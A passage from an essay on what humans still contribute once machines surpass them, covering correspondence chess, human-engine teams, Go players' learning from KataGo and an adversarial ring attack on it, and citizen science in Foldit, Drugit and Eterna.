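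In the 33rd final, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov died while ten of his games were still going. Those ten opponents each received a full point and a share of the title. The other six had already drawn with him, and they missed the championship by half a point despite going unbeaten through 16 games. Some forum posts, including one in the Lichess thread *ELO rating*, put the number of decisive games at zero, leaving out the ten wins that Tani recorded after Dronov's death.

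The 34th final began in December 2024 with only 15 players, because the organizers could not find 17 who had qualified and wanted to play. Tani reported that by August 2026, 54% of the games had finished, "unfortunately all in draws!" The remaining games may be less likely to end in draws, since players tend to agree the easy draws first.

The neural-network engines that Edwards blames can't be the whole explanation, because Nickel (2015), in *Correspondence Chess*, was already complaining that the share of draws kept rising. Nickel proposed giving three-quarters of a point to a player who stalemates an opponent. In 2018 Morrow expected that players would soon be able to adopt a safe repertoire and never lose. Morrow was less prescient about the new engines, and doubted that programs like AlphaZero could catch up with the knowledge stored in correspondence databases. Thomas A. Anderson, another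 centaur player, wrote in *correspondence chess in the age of NNUE* that neural networks had fixed some but not all of the weaknesses that people used to exploit.

### A simulated centaur

If some holes remain, a person might still help by knowing when to overrule the engine. Shoresh and Loewenstein measured how much such a choice could be worth, using a network called Maia in place of the person. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, which was trained on human games to predict the move a person would make and does so much more accurately than ordinary engines. The version in the experiment imitates a strong club player.

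Maia's partner was Leela, an engine that had learned only by playing itself. Both played without searching ahead, so each move was the network's first impression. When they agreed, the team played that move. When they disagreed, a chooser picked one of the two. The team played 1,000 games against a version of Stockfish, scoring one point for a win and half a point for a draw. In the first experiment the partners were about equally strong:

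| Who chose the moves | Average score per game |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.352 |
| Maia alone | 0.400 |
| Team with an expert chooser, shallow search | 0.478 |
| Team with an expert chooser, best result | 0.501 |
| Team with a trained chooser | 0.544 |
| Team with an "oracle" | 0.799 |

The oracle played out both suggested moves to the end of the game, using a copy of the actual opponent, and chose the one that turned out better. This doubled Maia's score. The expert chooser, a strong version of Stockfish that evaluated the two moves, achieved only about a quarter of the oracle's gain.

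Making the expert stronger hardly helped. It would have scored 0.942 playing for itself at its deepest setting, but its score never rose much above 0.5 when it chose moves for the team. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest a "curse of knowledge", in which the expert judges a move by how well it would follow it up itself, even though Maia and Leela have to play the rest of the game. The expert can therefore choose a move that works only if it is followed by strong moves the team won't find.

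The trained chooser achieved a little over a third of the oracle's gain. It received only the position, not the suggested moves, and learned from the results of games which partner to choose. It also learned some chess, such as paying more attention to pieces under attack, but there was no sign that it was predicting its partners' moves.

People would find it hard to copy the skill of the system that chose between Maia and Leela. Shoresh and Loewenstein looked for familiar features, such as pawn structure or king safety, that would explain when it preferred Maia, and none had more than a small effect. A simple weighted sum of the features chose the same partner every time. In the early 1980s, Danny Kopec and Ivan Bratko had found that people were better at positional problems, particularly those involving pawn structure, and machines were better at tactical ones. That rule of thumb did not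 explain the differences between Maia and Leela.

Shoresh and Loewenstein then replaced Leela with stronger versions and strengthened the opponent to match. At the first step up, both choosers still improved on Leela alone, and the expert now did better than the trained one. At the next two steps, neither improved on Leela. The oracle still did, though it seldom chose Maia's move. Maia's moves could therefore still help the team, but only in a few decisive positions that neither practical chooser could identify. Routing is hardest in this situation because there are few machine errors to catch and many chances for a false alarm.

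The oracle's score probably overstates what a human can contribute, because the oracle knew how the opponent would reply. No real player knows that, and anyone who did could benefit from choosing between almost any two reasonable moves. A fairer test of Maia, the human-like partner, would give the same oracle two different engines to choose between, then check whether replacing one of them with Maia raised the score. Maia is also a poor substitute for Edwards. It plays its first choice of move without further analysis, whereas he spent months on a position and could tell an engine to analyze it again. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to choose between two suggested moves than of how much a patient expert can add.

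### Two readings of the draws

One explanation for all the drawn finals is that the human now adds nothing. Seventeen people with different habits and ideas about planning use similar engines and draw every game. The post in *ELO rating* that counts no decisive games in the 33rd final draws this conclusion, and notes that a recent Candidates event, the stage before the final, had 136 draws and one win. The poster says the loser of that one game made a blunder that was not among the engine's top five suggestions, which would make the only visible human contribution in 137 games a negative one.

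The other explanation is that chess is a draw when both sides play soundly, so the better player can't show it. The Spectator reports that 75% of the games in one old match were decisive, compared with under 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five world championship matches, and attributes the change to fewer mistakes. Another poster in the Lichess thread explains that games from balanced openings no longer reveal which of two top engines is better. Developers instead measure progress from openings that give one side a large advantage, playing each game twice so that each engine gets both colours, and differences in strength then reappear. Level openings can hide a real difference between two people in the same way.

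The second explanation seems right about why the draws happen, but it doesn't show that people still contribute to results in ordinary correspondence chess. If the machine alone would draw, a person who also draws has added nothing to the score, however deep their understanding. It is still unclear whether the machine alone would draw every game at this level. Edwards calls that a fantasy and challenges anyone who believes it to prove it. One Lichess poster is confident that Stockfish would do it with three minutes a move, but doesn't know anyone who could be bothered to try. The experiment would be easy to run and would do more to settle the question than another drawn final.

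Correspondence players are trying to make their results vary again. ChessBase's *Not all draws are the same* discusses a scoring system that splits the points 3–1 when a game is drawn but one side has more material. Contributors to Uski's *ICCF tries to value draws* mention a trial for highly rated players that starts from unbalanced openings like those in the engine championships. From such openings, a good human plan could gain half a point. To show that the plan came from the human, though, someone would have to run an engine by itself from the same positions, with the same hardware and number of days.

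## What have Go players contributed since AlphaGo?

Professional Go games show how much people can learn from a machine that has overtaken them. They cannot show whether a person improves a machine's play, because professionals compete without engines. A few games against engines show where the machines are still weak.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Nobody can calculate more than a tiny fraction of the possibilities, so professionals built up rules of thumb over centuries, such as not invading corners early. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. The engine Leela came out in February 2017, and professionals could then check those rules against a program at home.

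### Seventy-one years of moves

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. Their judge was KataGo, a free engine stronger than AlphaGo. For each position KataGo picked its own move and estimated the chance of winning after that move (W_engine) and after the player's (W_player). This took 10,000 simulated game patterns per move, or 58 billion in all. The quality of a move, in percentage points, is

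quality = 100 − (W_engine − W_player)

If KataGo gives its own move a 52% chance of winning and the player's move 49%, the player scores 97.

Shin and colleagues measured novelty by finding the first move at which a game's sequence of moves differed from those of every earlier game in the database, then subtracting that move's number from 60. Games that diverge earlier therefore score higher, with a game that diverges at move 10 scoring 50.

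The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. The estimates control for differences between players, so the rise does not simply reflect stronger players joining the profession. Novelty had been slowly falling, because new moves are harder to find as the record of past games grows, but it jumped at about the same time.

Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition may explain the long plateau. Go is a regular environment, and professionals practise for years, but before 2017 their clearest feedback was the result of the game, whereas an engine scores each move within seconds. A game's result depends on well over a hundred moves by each side, so a poor opening habit could persist for generations if everyone shared it.

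Shin and colleagues suggest that novelty may have helped cause the improvement. Their regression, which compares moves at the same stage of the game, gives these averages, in percentage points of winning chance:

| | Before AlphaGo | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First new move of a game | −0.61 | +0.50 | +1.11 |
| All other moves | 0 (baseline) | +0.60 | +0.60 |

Before AlphaGo, a professional's first move that departed from recorded games was usually worse than their other moves. Afterwards the gap almost disappeared, though new moves were still about 0.1 points worse than the rest. Each game has only one such move among the 60, so the extra improvement in new moves accounts for less than 0.01 points of the average gain of about 0.6. New moves might also have helped by leading to positions that players handle better, which this regression does not test. The other moves are not all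 traditional either, because they include everything played after the new move, in positions no professional had faced before.

### Memory or judgment?

Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether players had improved just by memorizing the engine's moves. When they removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves still showed improvement. Replies to an opponent's first departure from the engine's line, where a memorized sequence would run out, also improved. So did moves 21 to 50, although by move 21, 99% of games no longer match any other game on record. The researchers also added 600,000 moves from engine-against-engine games to the database and dated them just before AlphaGo, so that moves borrowed from such games would no longer count as new, but the jump in novelty hardly changed.

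These tests make it unlikely that players only memorized whole openings, but they are weaker evidence against memorization of smaller patterns. A player can learn an engine's sequence for one corner and use it in a game where the full board is new. The test that removes KataGo's own choices also fails to detect players who copy the second-best suggestion or an older engine's top move. Every professional gained access to engines at about the same time, so there is no comparison group without them.

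In *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021) analysed 750,990 moves by 1,242 professionals in 25,033 games from 2015 to 2019. Before the Go engine Leela was released, the average move gave up 2.47 percentage points of winning chance compared with the engine's best move. Afterwards the loss was 0.756 points smaller, or about 30%. Younger players improved more than older ones, as one would expect if the engines caused the change and younger players used them more.

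The gains were largest early in the game, where players can most easily memorize what an engine recommends. But players also made 0.15 to 0.50 fewer serious errors per game, which Choi and colleagues define as moves that lower the chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. The drop in winning chance from a player's worst mistake in a game also shrank by 4 to 7 points. Players probably both memorized better openings and became somewhat better at judging unfamiliar positions. Neither study covers much of the later game. Choi and colleagues' data amount to 30 moves per game, and a professional game can last more than 200.

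The size of the effect is also disputed. *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (TuesdayBornWhale, 2025), a blog post by a competitive Go player who trains with AI, argues that Shin and colleagues' data show only a minimal effect. That seems too harsh by the engine's standard. A player who saved 0.756 percentage points on each of 30 moves would give away about 23 fewer percentage points of winning chance. But as in chess, an engine's evaluation can be a poor guide to games between people. One mistake in the middle of the game can wipe out a small early lead, so better openings may affect who wins much less than that total suggests.

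### The same openings

The jump in novelty is hard to reconcile with players' accounts of their own games. *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* (Michelle Kim, MIT Technology Review, 2026) describes professionals who memorize the same efficient openings and train to reproduce the engine's moves as closely as they can. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, studies with KataGo every morning and tries to work out the reasons for the moves it recommends. The Chinese champion Ke Jie said in 2021 that watching the same openings over and over was tiring and painful.

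The most quoted figure comes from a 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League (baduk is the Korean name for Go), in which Shin Jin-seo's moves matched the AI's 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5% for all players. This is weaker evidence of copying than the players' own accounts, because strong players evidently agreed with engines quite often before there were any to copy. About 40% of the moves in Shin and colleagues' database match KataGo's choice, and 66 of the 71 years it covers came before AlphaGo. The comparison between the two studies is rough, because their figures probably cover different parts of the game.

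Both findings can be true. If professionals settled on five ways to play each corner, the four corners would allow 625 combinations, before counting the order of the moves. Many games would be new to the database by move 20, but spectators would still feel they had seen every part before. Shin and colleagues' measure also compares games with the historical record, so it rises when the whole profession switches to new openings, even if those openings are similar to one another.

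Players often gain intuition from the engine without an explanation. Kim Chae-young, one of the strongest women in the game, told MIT Technology Review, "The intuition I had built up over the years turned out to be wrong." She describes learning from KataGo as developing a gut feeling more than reasoning through each move. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, says that top players cannot yet deduce the general principles behind the engine's choices. They can recognize a good move without knowing why it is good, much like the nurses who sensed an infection before they could name the signs.

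Engines have also made strong training available to more people. According to Nam, professionals used to learn by studying under leading men and playing in circles that women found hard to enter. Now anyone can study with KataGo. In 2022 Choi Jeong became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament, which she lost to Shin Jin-seo. In 2024 Kim Chae-young won the Korean Go League's postseason playoffs as the only woman taking part. She says seeing the engine find mistakes in top men's games broke a psychological barrier.

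We can't tell from two successful players how much of this progress came from engines. A poster in Matovic's forum thread *Article* (2026) asks why chess engines have not narrowed the gap between men and women in the same way. Another replies that Go training was much less accessible to women, since students traditionally lived in a master's house. If so, engines help most in fields where human teaching was hardest to get.

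### Playing KataGo with a head start

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo in Seoul with a two-stone handicap. In *go lives*, Lantz compares this handicap to one extra move at the start and values it at about 18 or 19 points of territory. Shin had five hours per game. KataGo ran on four graphics cards, had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns.

Shin Jin-seo lost the first game badly. He said afterwards that KataGo's third move surprised him so much that he wanted to ask for a restart (羊城晚报, *第三次围棋"人机大战"开打*, 2026). He avoided fighting and gradually lost his lead, until a small mistake at move 90 forced him into an attack that failed.

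In the second game, Shin Jin-seo played a long corner sequence that filled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. He won by 4.5 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). In the third, he built territory, stayed out of major fights and won by 11.5 points, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026).

Luck could have played some part in a match this short. Lantz also reports that FineArt, another strong engine, wins about 90% of two-stone games against professionals. A player with a 10% chance in each game would win at least two out of three only about 3% of the time, so probably either Shin Jin-seo is much better at two-stone games than a typical professional or KataGo was weaker under these conditions.

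According to *シン・ジンソがKataGoに勝った夜、人間の囲碁はまだ終わっていないのか* (technews, 2026), Shin Jinseo said after the match that copying the AI's style in the first game had led to fierce fighting, and that it worked better to build the game in his own way. The expert chooser in the chess experiment with Maia and Leela had a similar problem. The engine's best move may be a bad choice for someone who has to play the next hundred moves unaided. A person who is ahead and knows their own limits can do better with a simpler move that the engine scores slightly lower.

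That is a real skill, and the engine's ranking of moves doesn't provide it. It helps a person cope with being the weaker player, but it would not improve KataGo's own play.

### A trap that another program found

In February 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur but a much weaker player than KataGo, won 14 of 15 games against it with no head start and no computer help during play. ZME Science's *AI humiliated the world's Go champions, now humans are making a comeback* called the victory decisive.

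Pelrine discovered the weakness as part of a research group that had trained a program only to beat KataGo, rewarding it for wins against KataGo and not for good play in general. The group's early attack used moves that even a middling player could counter, but it got KataGo to end the game before its win was secure, as *Champion Model Is No Go* explains. That attack depended on how KataGo handled the end of the game. A later version of the program exposed a more serious fault in KataGo's judgment.

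The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of connected stones around a small group of the attacker's own. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside while also playing elsewhere on the board. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe almost until the attacker captures it. By then, KataGo loses so many stones that the game is over. A person who counts the empty points next to the ring can see the danger much earlier.

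More search did not protect KataGo from the attack. According to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, the attacking program won 72% of its games using about 600 steps of search per move, while KataGo used ten million. The attacker was not generally superhuman, and strong human players could learn its method, contrary to the post's initial assumption that the program must be too strong for any human to copy.

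Pelrine contributed by understanding the trap well enough to set it himself. The program could only produce games in which KataGo lost. Pelrine had to recognize what those games had in common, start a ring against an opponent that varied its replies, and judge when to close in. His wins also showed that exploiting the fault did not require an inhumanly precise sequence of moves.

People had found weak spots in Go programs before. In his fourth game against AlphaGo, Lee Sedol played a wedge at move 78 that the program had not anticipated, and it made a string of poor moves and resigned. Lee found the move without help from a program. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, an early account of KataGo's development, lists large fights and certain unusual shapes as known weaknesses, where humans could sometimes do better than the engines. It also discusses a problem from *Igo Hatsuyoron*, an old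 Japanese collection, that nearly defeated every engine of the time. KataGo's developers used the problem to test whether a program could learn such a position through training. People had supplied the problem and recognized that the engines were getting it wrong.

The ring fault was hard to fix. KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences: training on hand-built positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring, so the engines had learned to avoid particular examples without learning what made a ring vulnerable.

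Shin Jin-seo won his 2026 match by protecting his head start. He did not try to set this trap, so his games don't show whether the repairs fixed the fault.

The title *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* overstates the evidence if "superhuman" refers to ordinary games, in which KataGo beats the best living players. It fairly describes KataGo in 2023 if "superhuman" means able to beat anyone who has studied its weaknesses. A long winning record is good evidence of how an engine does against its usual opponents, but much weaker evidence of how it does against someone looking for a flaw to exploit.

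### What the engines still lack

Of the six kinds of contribution, finding the machine's faults has the clearest support in Go. The most important discovery since 2016 came from a program, but people built it to look for faults, chose what to look for, and understood what it had found.

There is much less evidence that people still produce moves the engines need. The new moves in Shin and colleagues' study were new to other professionals, but on average KataGo rated its own moves higher. Engines can also train without human games. After three days of doing so, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. Neither the professionals nor Pelrine played in a team with an engine, so these cases don't show whether people can help by choosing among an engine's moves.

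Professionals now play better unaided, but they still struggle to put the engines' principles into words. A commenter on *How Go players disempower themselves to AI* argues that engines are worse partners for reviewing a game because they are so strong and cannot discuss it. Human teachers therefore still have a role, at least until a program can explain its moves.

People still decide which games are worth playing and watching. Park Jeong-sang, a Korean commentator, told MIT Technology Review that games between engines are too complex to follow and too flawless to be exciting. Fans would rather watch people make mistakes and recover from them.

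## What is left for Foldit players after AlphaFold?

The online game Foldit is a promising place to look for human contributions because laboratory experiments on proteins can show that a person was right when a program was wrong. In chess and Go, the best available check on a move is usually an engine. Foldit players' contributions are hard to isolate, though, because their work is mixed with that of scripts, filters and professional scientists, and researchers have seldom run a strong program alone for comparison.

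### How the game works

A protein is a chain of amino acids that normally folds into the shape with the lowest energy. Foldit players can pull parts of the chain around, tie parts together with virtual rubber bands, or use automatic tools such as "Wiggle", which makes many small adjustments that lower the energy. Players score higher for shapes with lower energy, as estimated by the energy function of Rosetta, a protein-modelling program. Few of the top players work in biochemistry.

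*Protein design by citizen scientists* (Koepnick and Haydon, 2019) traces the idea for Foldit to volunteers who had lent their home computers to Rosetta. By 2006, some of them wanted to do more than watch a screensaver of proteins folding. The game opened in 2008.

In 2010 Foldit's developers published a test on ten proteins whose structures were not yet public. Players beat Rosetta's best automatic method on five and roughly matched it on three. On the other two Rosetta came closer, but its answers were still basically wrong. In one puzzle the starting model had two neighbouring strands in each other's places. To swap them, a player had to pull the structure apart, which made the score much worse before it got better. Rosetta tried some partly swapped shapes but discarded them because their energy was too high. About 8% of players made the swap, and the top-scoring model was 1.4 ångströms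 (ten-billionths of a metre) from the true structure, compared with 4.5 for Rosetta's. Players could do much worse when they had to start from an unfolded chain.

Foldit players' best-known success came in 2011, when they helped solve the structure of a monkey virus's protease, an enzyme that cuts up other proteins. Crystallographers had X-ray data from the protease but could not work out its structure, because their usual method needs a roughly correct model to start from. *High-resolution structure of a retroviral protease folded as a monomer* mentions "countless attempts" that failed before the players provided such a model, so they clearly added something to what the programs of 2011 could do.

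### Designs that fooled the energy function

In *De novo protein design by citizen scientists* (2019), Koepnick, Flatten and colleagues gave players a week to invent a new protein shape and choose a sequence of 60 to 100 amino acids that would fold into it.

The first top-scoring designs were long, stretched-out helices with no core. Rosetta scored them well because a chain can avoid a lot of strain by not folding. But a protein folds reliably only if its intended shape has lower energy than every alternative, and the score measures only the intended shape's energy. Koepnick and colleagues added rules, such as a minimum share of amino acids buried in the interior, and players began producing compact bundles of helices.

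Helices still scored better than anything else, so the researchers next limited them to half of the protein. Players then made mixtures of helices and flat sheets that looked like experts' designs, but most of these designs failed in the laboratory. According to Koepnick and Haydon, progress stalled for two years, until players noticed a discrepancy in the tools for designing backbones (the backbone is the chain without its side groups). Rosetta was underestimating the energy of strained backbones. Professional users had not noticed because they usually built their models from fragments of natural proteins, where such strain is rare. Players did not work this way, and their search for points led them to shapes whose energy Rosetta underestimated.

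Koepnick and colleagues made the penalty for strain steeper, restricted loops to 19 unstrained turns and added better building tools. The laboratory results improved sharply:

| Designs | Tested | Folded as intended | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundles of helices | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| Helices and sheets, before the changes | 37 | 4 | 11% |
| Helices and sheets, after the changes | 97 | 46 | 47% |
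| All | 146 | 56 | 38% |

The 56 successes came from 36 players and covered 20 different folds, one of them unknown in nature. The researchers determined detailed structures for four of the 56, and all four closely matched the players' models.

The correction to the energy function may have mattered more than the proteins, because it became part of Rosetta and reached scientists who had never played Foldit. KataGo's weakness was discovered in a similar way, but a program found it first. A program that sampled strained backbones as freely as the players did could presumably have found Rosetta's flaw too, but someone would still have had to recognize the high scores as a fault.

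Players do not always notice when the score is misleading. In one round of CASP, a blind challenge in predicting protein structures, Foldit staff found a target on which scores improved as models moved away from the true structure. Most players spent their time moving away from it, and their sense of what a protein should look like did not stop them.

It is also unclear how much of the 2019 success rate was due to human judgment, because Koepnick and colleagues did not test automatic designs made with the corrected energy function in the laboratory alongside the players' designs. The players did search differently from automatic methods. The path to one design, Foldit1, had 17 points at which players went back and tried another branch, while a typical automatic method has two.

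### What AlphaFold took over

AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure from its sequence, which was Foldit's original task. Foldit's *AlphaFold*, a post from January 2020, explains that the game was already moving away from prediction because its staff thought players had more to offer in designing proteins and building models from microscope data. The first version of AlphaFold had correctly predicted the structure of Foldit3, a player-designed protein with no natural relatives to use as clues, and the 2020 version was far more accurate.

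DeepMind released the newer version's code in July 2021, and Foldit soon made it a tool for players. *The AlphaFold prediction tool in Foldit*, by Foldit staff member bkoep, explains that a player uploads a design and a server runs AlphaFold on its sequence. The player gets back a predicted shape, AlphaFold's confidence in it, and its similarity to the intended shape. Staff advised players to aim for at least 80% on both confidence and similarity, but neither affected the Foldit score.

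The AlphaFold tool gives players evidence that the Foldit score doesn't, about whether a sequence is more likely to fold into a different shape from the one they designed. In Foldit's *2027* (2021), a design puzzle with the new tool, the player spvincent changed a single amino acid. The score, around 13,000, dropped by 3 points, while AlphaFold's similarity figure fell from 80.7% to 61.3%. Staff replied that small changes can make a protein fold differently, but that it was hard to know whether this one would without further analysis or a laboratory test.

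AlphaFold would also have been useful for choosing which designs to test. bkoep applied it to the designs from the 2019 study, counting 148 of them. Rejecting those with an AlphaFold confidence below 80% would have kept 50 of the 56 successes and raised the success rate from 38% to over 60%. At least 59 of the 92 failures would therefore not have been tested in the laboratory, although all of them had passed an earlier computer screening. The filter might do less well on new designs if bkoep chose the 80% threshold after seeing these results. An older neural network seemed to be just as good at spotting failures. A program could now do much of the choosing, but the players still supplied the designs.

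Players also soon found that the new tool sometimes predicted completely wrong structures when they gave it sequences of natural proteins. This happened because Foldit's version of AlphaFold skipped the search for related natural sequences to save time. The full AlphaFold gets much of its information from that search.

### Repairing old crystal structures

Players have also tried to improve structures that scientists had already published. Crystallographers use X-rays to map the electrons in a protein crystal, then fit atoms into the map. If the map is blurry, they can easily misplace some atoms. In a 2016 contest described in *Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework*, a team of Foldit players produced a more accurate model than trained crystallographers, undergraduates or the automatic programs of the time.

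In *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers*, Petrides, Joosten and colleagues (2025) gave players 58 poor structures from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures. Each puzzle lasted a week and drew about 80,000 solutions on average. The researchers took the 100 best-scoring solutions that differed enough from one another and refined them with PDB-REDO, an automated pipeline for improving old crystal structures, and a program then picked a winner. The researchers ran the full pipeline twice for each protein, once starting from the archived structure and once from the players' winner.

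Starting from the players' model gave a better overall MolProbity score in 43 of the 58 cases and a worse one in 13. MolProbity is a program that checks whether a model is physically plausible, for example whether atoms are too close together. Crystallographers also set aside some of the X-ray measurements while fitting a model and then check the model against them. The fit to these held-out measurements showed no clear trend, with four structures becoming significantly better and four significantly worse.

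Held-out data provide a more independent check than geometry, because players competed on Foldit's score, which rewards plausible geometry. But the procedure should have favoured the players on held-out data too, because the program chose their winning model from many candidates largely by its fit to those data. Even so, a model that fits the data equally well and has fewer colliding atoms is usually an improvement. In a yeast protein called TIM44, the new model moved one amino acid by 3.2 ångströms. That amino acid is the same in all 1,522 related sequences the researchers checked, so its position probably matters to biologists.

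Some of the improvement probably came from human skill. Most of the winning players who described their methods had used automatic tools and also moved atoms by hand, and one player, Galaxie, had the best solution in ten puzzles. But some winning solutions used only scripts and automatic tools. *Algorithm discovery by protein folding game players* (2011) explains that players can write their strategies down as "recipes" for a computer to run, and they have long been able to do so. A recipe may contain its author's intuition, but nobody has to supply that intuition again when it runs. Petrides and colleagues take the script-only winners as a sign that automatic fitting could be much better.

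Mass search could explain another part. Many of the 80,000 solutions were probably successive versions of the same model, but PDB-REDO alone had only one starting point per protein. The players also had an advantage because Petrides and colleagues had put each structure through five rounds of refinement in another program, Phenix, before the puzzle opened. The archived structures in the comparison were not prepared this way. Running the best recipes on the prepared structures, with as much computing time as the players used, would show how much the people added.

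PDB-REDO is also a conservative baseline, since it makes only changes that are very unlikely to do harm. The study did not include a current AI model builder. As with Quantum Moves, beating one automatic method does not show that people can beat the best one.

The players' models are useful even if a program could have produced them. PDB-REDO now checks for a Foldit model automatically and uses it unless the archived one fits the data clearly better. It chose the Foldit model in 42 of the 58 test cases. Petrides and colleagues point out that programs like AlphaFold depend on an accurate archive, so players who repair it may also be improving the data used to train later programs.

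### One molecule out of 6,500

Drugit is a version of Foldit in which players design small molecules, the kind used in most pills. In *Drugit*, Scott, Smethurst and colleagues (2025) asked players for molecules that bind to VHL, a protein that helps cells mark other proteins for destruction. The existing strong binders shared a chemical core that makes them hard to turn into pills, so players had to vary or replace it.

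Over ten puzzles, 160 players contributed new molecules. Software and professional chemists then reduced the number drastically:

| Stage | Molecules |
|---|---|
| Distinct proposals | about 6,500 |
| Left after automatic filters | 1,073 |
| Left after modelling and chemists' revisions | more than 260 |
| Sent for detailed binding calculations | more than 50 |
| Shortlisted for expert ranking | 19 |
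| Confirmed as a binder | 1 |

The binder came from a design by Nicm25, a player with no formal training in medicinal chemistry. A crystal structure showed that it sat in VHL as the player had intended, although the three-dimensional arrangement of the form that bound differed slightly from the design. It binds weakly. Compared with an early molecule from professional research on VHL, it was about half as potent in one test and a sixth as strong in another. The sample was a mixture of four forms, so these figures probably underestimate the best one.

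Six of the 19 shortlisted molecules came from an experienced medicinal chemist on the evaluation team, who had played in his spare time. The selection was blind to the players' identities. None of the chemist's six bound, but this is only weak evidence that the amateur was more skilled, because a single success placed at random among the 19 would have missed the chemist's six about two times in three.

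Nicm25 supplied the idea, and the experts used their software to find it among thousands of others. Rosetta's score helped little, because it did not correlate strongly with actual binding. Players again exploited what the score left out, designing excessively greasy molecules in the first puzzle until the researchers added a penalty for them. Scott and colleagues did not give an AI designer the same task and number of laboratory tests, so a program might have found an equally good or better molecule.

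### The missing test

The closest thing to such a comparison is CACHE, a series of blind challenges in which teams propose small molecules to bind a protein and an independent laboratory tests them. *CACHE Challenge #2* (2025) reports on 23 teams that used computational methods, including machine learning, and on tests of 1,957 compounds. According to Foldit, two of the 76 compounds made from its players' designs (2.6%) advanced to the next round, compared with 46 of the 1,957 from all teams (2.4%), so the players were about average.

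In the third challenge, Foldit found the second-highest number of first-round hits, as rmoretti, another staff member, reports in *CACHE #3 and CASP Results Posted*. The organizers wanted new kinds of molecule and judged all of Foldit's hits too similar to known ones. *CACHE Challenge #3* (2025) found that the best hits in the whole challenge were also too similar to known molecules. Foldit's *SARS Nsp3 CACHE Challenge preliminary results* explains that software chose the roughly 100 Foldit entries from about 2,000 player designs. These results suggest that players and a good filter can keep up with computational teams, but they don't show how well the filter would have done with molecules generated by a program.

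Koepnick and colleagues divided protein design into two steps, inventing a backbone and finding a sequence that folds into it. They saw the most room for human creativity in the first step, because no computer can list all the possible backbones. The Institute for Protein Design, which helps to run Foldit, now offers AI programs for both steps. RFdiffusion generates new backbones in seconds, and ProteinMPNN designs sequences for them. No blind test has yet compared Foldit players with these programs, although the RNA game Eterna has come closer to one.

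A useful test would compare players and programs on the same targets, with the same filter, the same number of laboratory tests and the source of each design hidden. It should also include teams of players who edit the programs' designs, and the programs working alone should get as much time and computing power as those teams.

The test would have to be large if it involved designing proteins that bind to a target, which is harder than designing proteins that fold. None of 99 player designs bound appreciably to the coronavirus spike protein, according to bkoep's *Experiment results for coronavirus spike binders*, and none of 100 worked against a human protein involved in inflammation, according to bkoep's *Experiment results for IL6R binders*. Professional scientists found a strong spike binder, but they made over two million computer designs and ran more than 118,000 laboratory tests, according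 to the Institute for Protein Design's *Antiviral proteins block coronavirus infection in the lab* (2020). If one in 10,000 designs from either group worked, the scientists could expect about a dozen binders and the players would almost certainly get none.

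## Have machines caught up with human RNA designers?

The researchers behind the RNA game Eterna have run a contest between players and AI methods, which Foldit still lacks. Both designed sequences for the same targets, and a laboratory made and measured the designs. The players did better at first, but the AI methods matched them in less than a year.

### Choosing a sequence that folds

RNA is a chain of units called nucleotides, each carrying one of four bases: A, C, G or U. G pairs with C, A pairs with U, and G also forms a weaker pair with U. Stretches of the chain that pair with each other form double-stranded stems, and the unpaired nucleotides form loops. The molecule's secondary structure is the list of which nucleotides pair with which. Its three-dimensional structure is how the stems and loops pack together.

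An RNA designer usually starts with a secondary structure and looks for a sequence that will fold into it. If the target has 25 pairs and 30 unpaired nucleotides, the designer can fill each pair in six ways (three kinds of pair, either way round) and each unpaired position in four, so 6²⁵ × 4³⁰, or about 3 × 10³⁷, sequences could in principle form the target. The hard part is finding one that isn't more stable in a different structure. Using only G–C pairs makes the stems strong, for example, but then a G in one stem can easily pair with a C from another.

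Pseudoknots make RNA design harder. In a simpler structure, the base pairs nest inside one another, like brackets in a sentence. In a pseudoknot, nucleotides in the loop of one stem pair with nucleotides outside that stem, so the pairs cross. If position i pairs with j and k pairs with l, the two pairs cross when i < k < j < l.

Without crossings, a program can find the lowest-energy structure by solving every short stretch of the chain and combining the answers, which takes time roughly proportional to the cube of the chain's length. With arbitrary crossings, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every long sequence. Practical programs handle only some kinds of crossing or give an approximate answer. Pseudoknots matter because some viruses use them to make a cell's protein-building machinery shift its reading frame, and they help some RNAs act as enzymes or sensors.

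### Rules from the laboratory

Eterna players choose bases on screen and see a program's prediction of how the molecule will fold. Researchers then synthesize designs and test them by chemical mapping, usually with a method called SHAPE. A reagent attaches mainly to flexible, unpaired nucleotides, and sequencing shows which ones reacted, so players can see which parts of a design failed to fold. Foldit players mostly had to learn from a computed score, so Eterna comes much closer to Kahneman and Klein's conditions for developing a reliable intuition.

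*RNA design rules from a massive open laboratory* (Lee, Kladwang and colleagues, 2014) described what a community of 37,000 players had learned from dozens of rounds of laboratory results. The players worked out how to solve design problems on which existing programs failed, and they wrote down their strategies as rules. Several of the rules for avoiding wrong folds were new to specialists.

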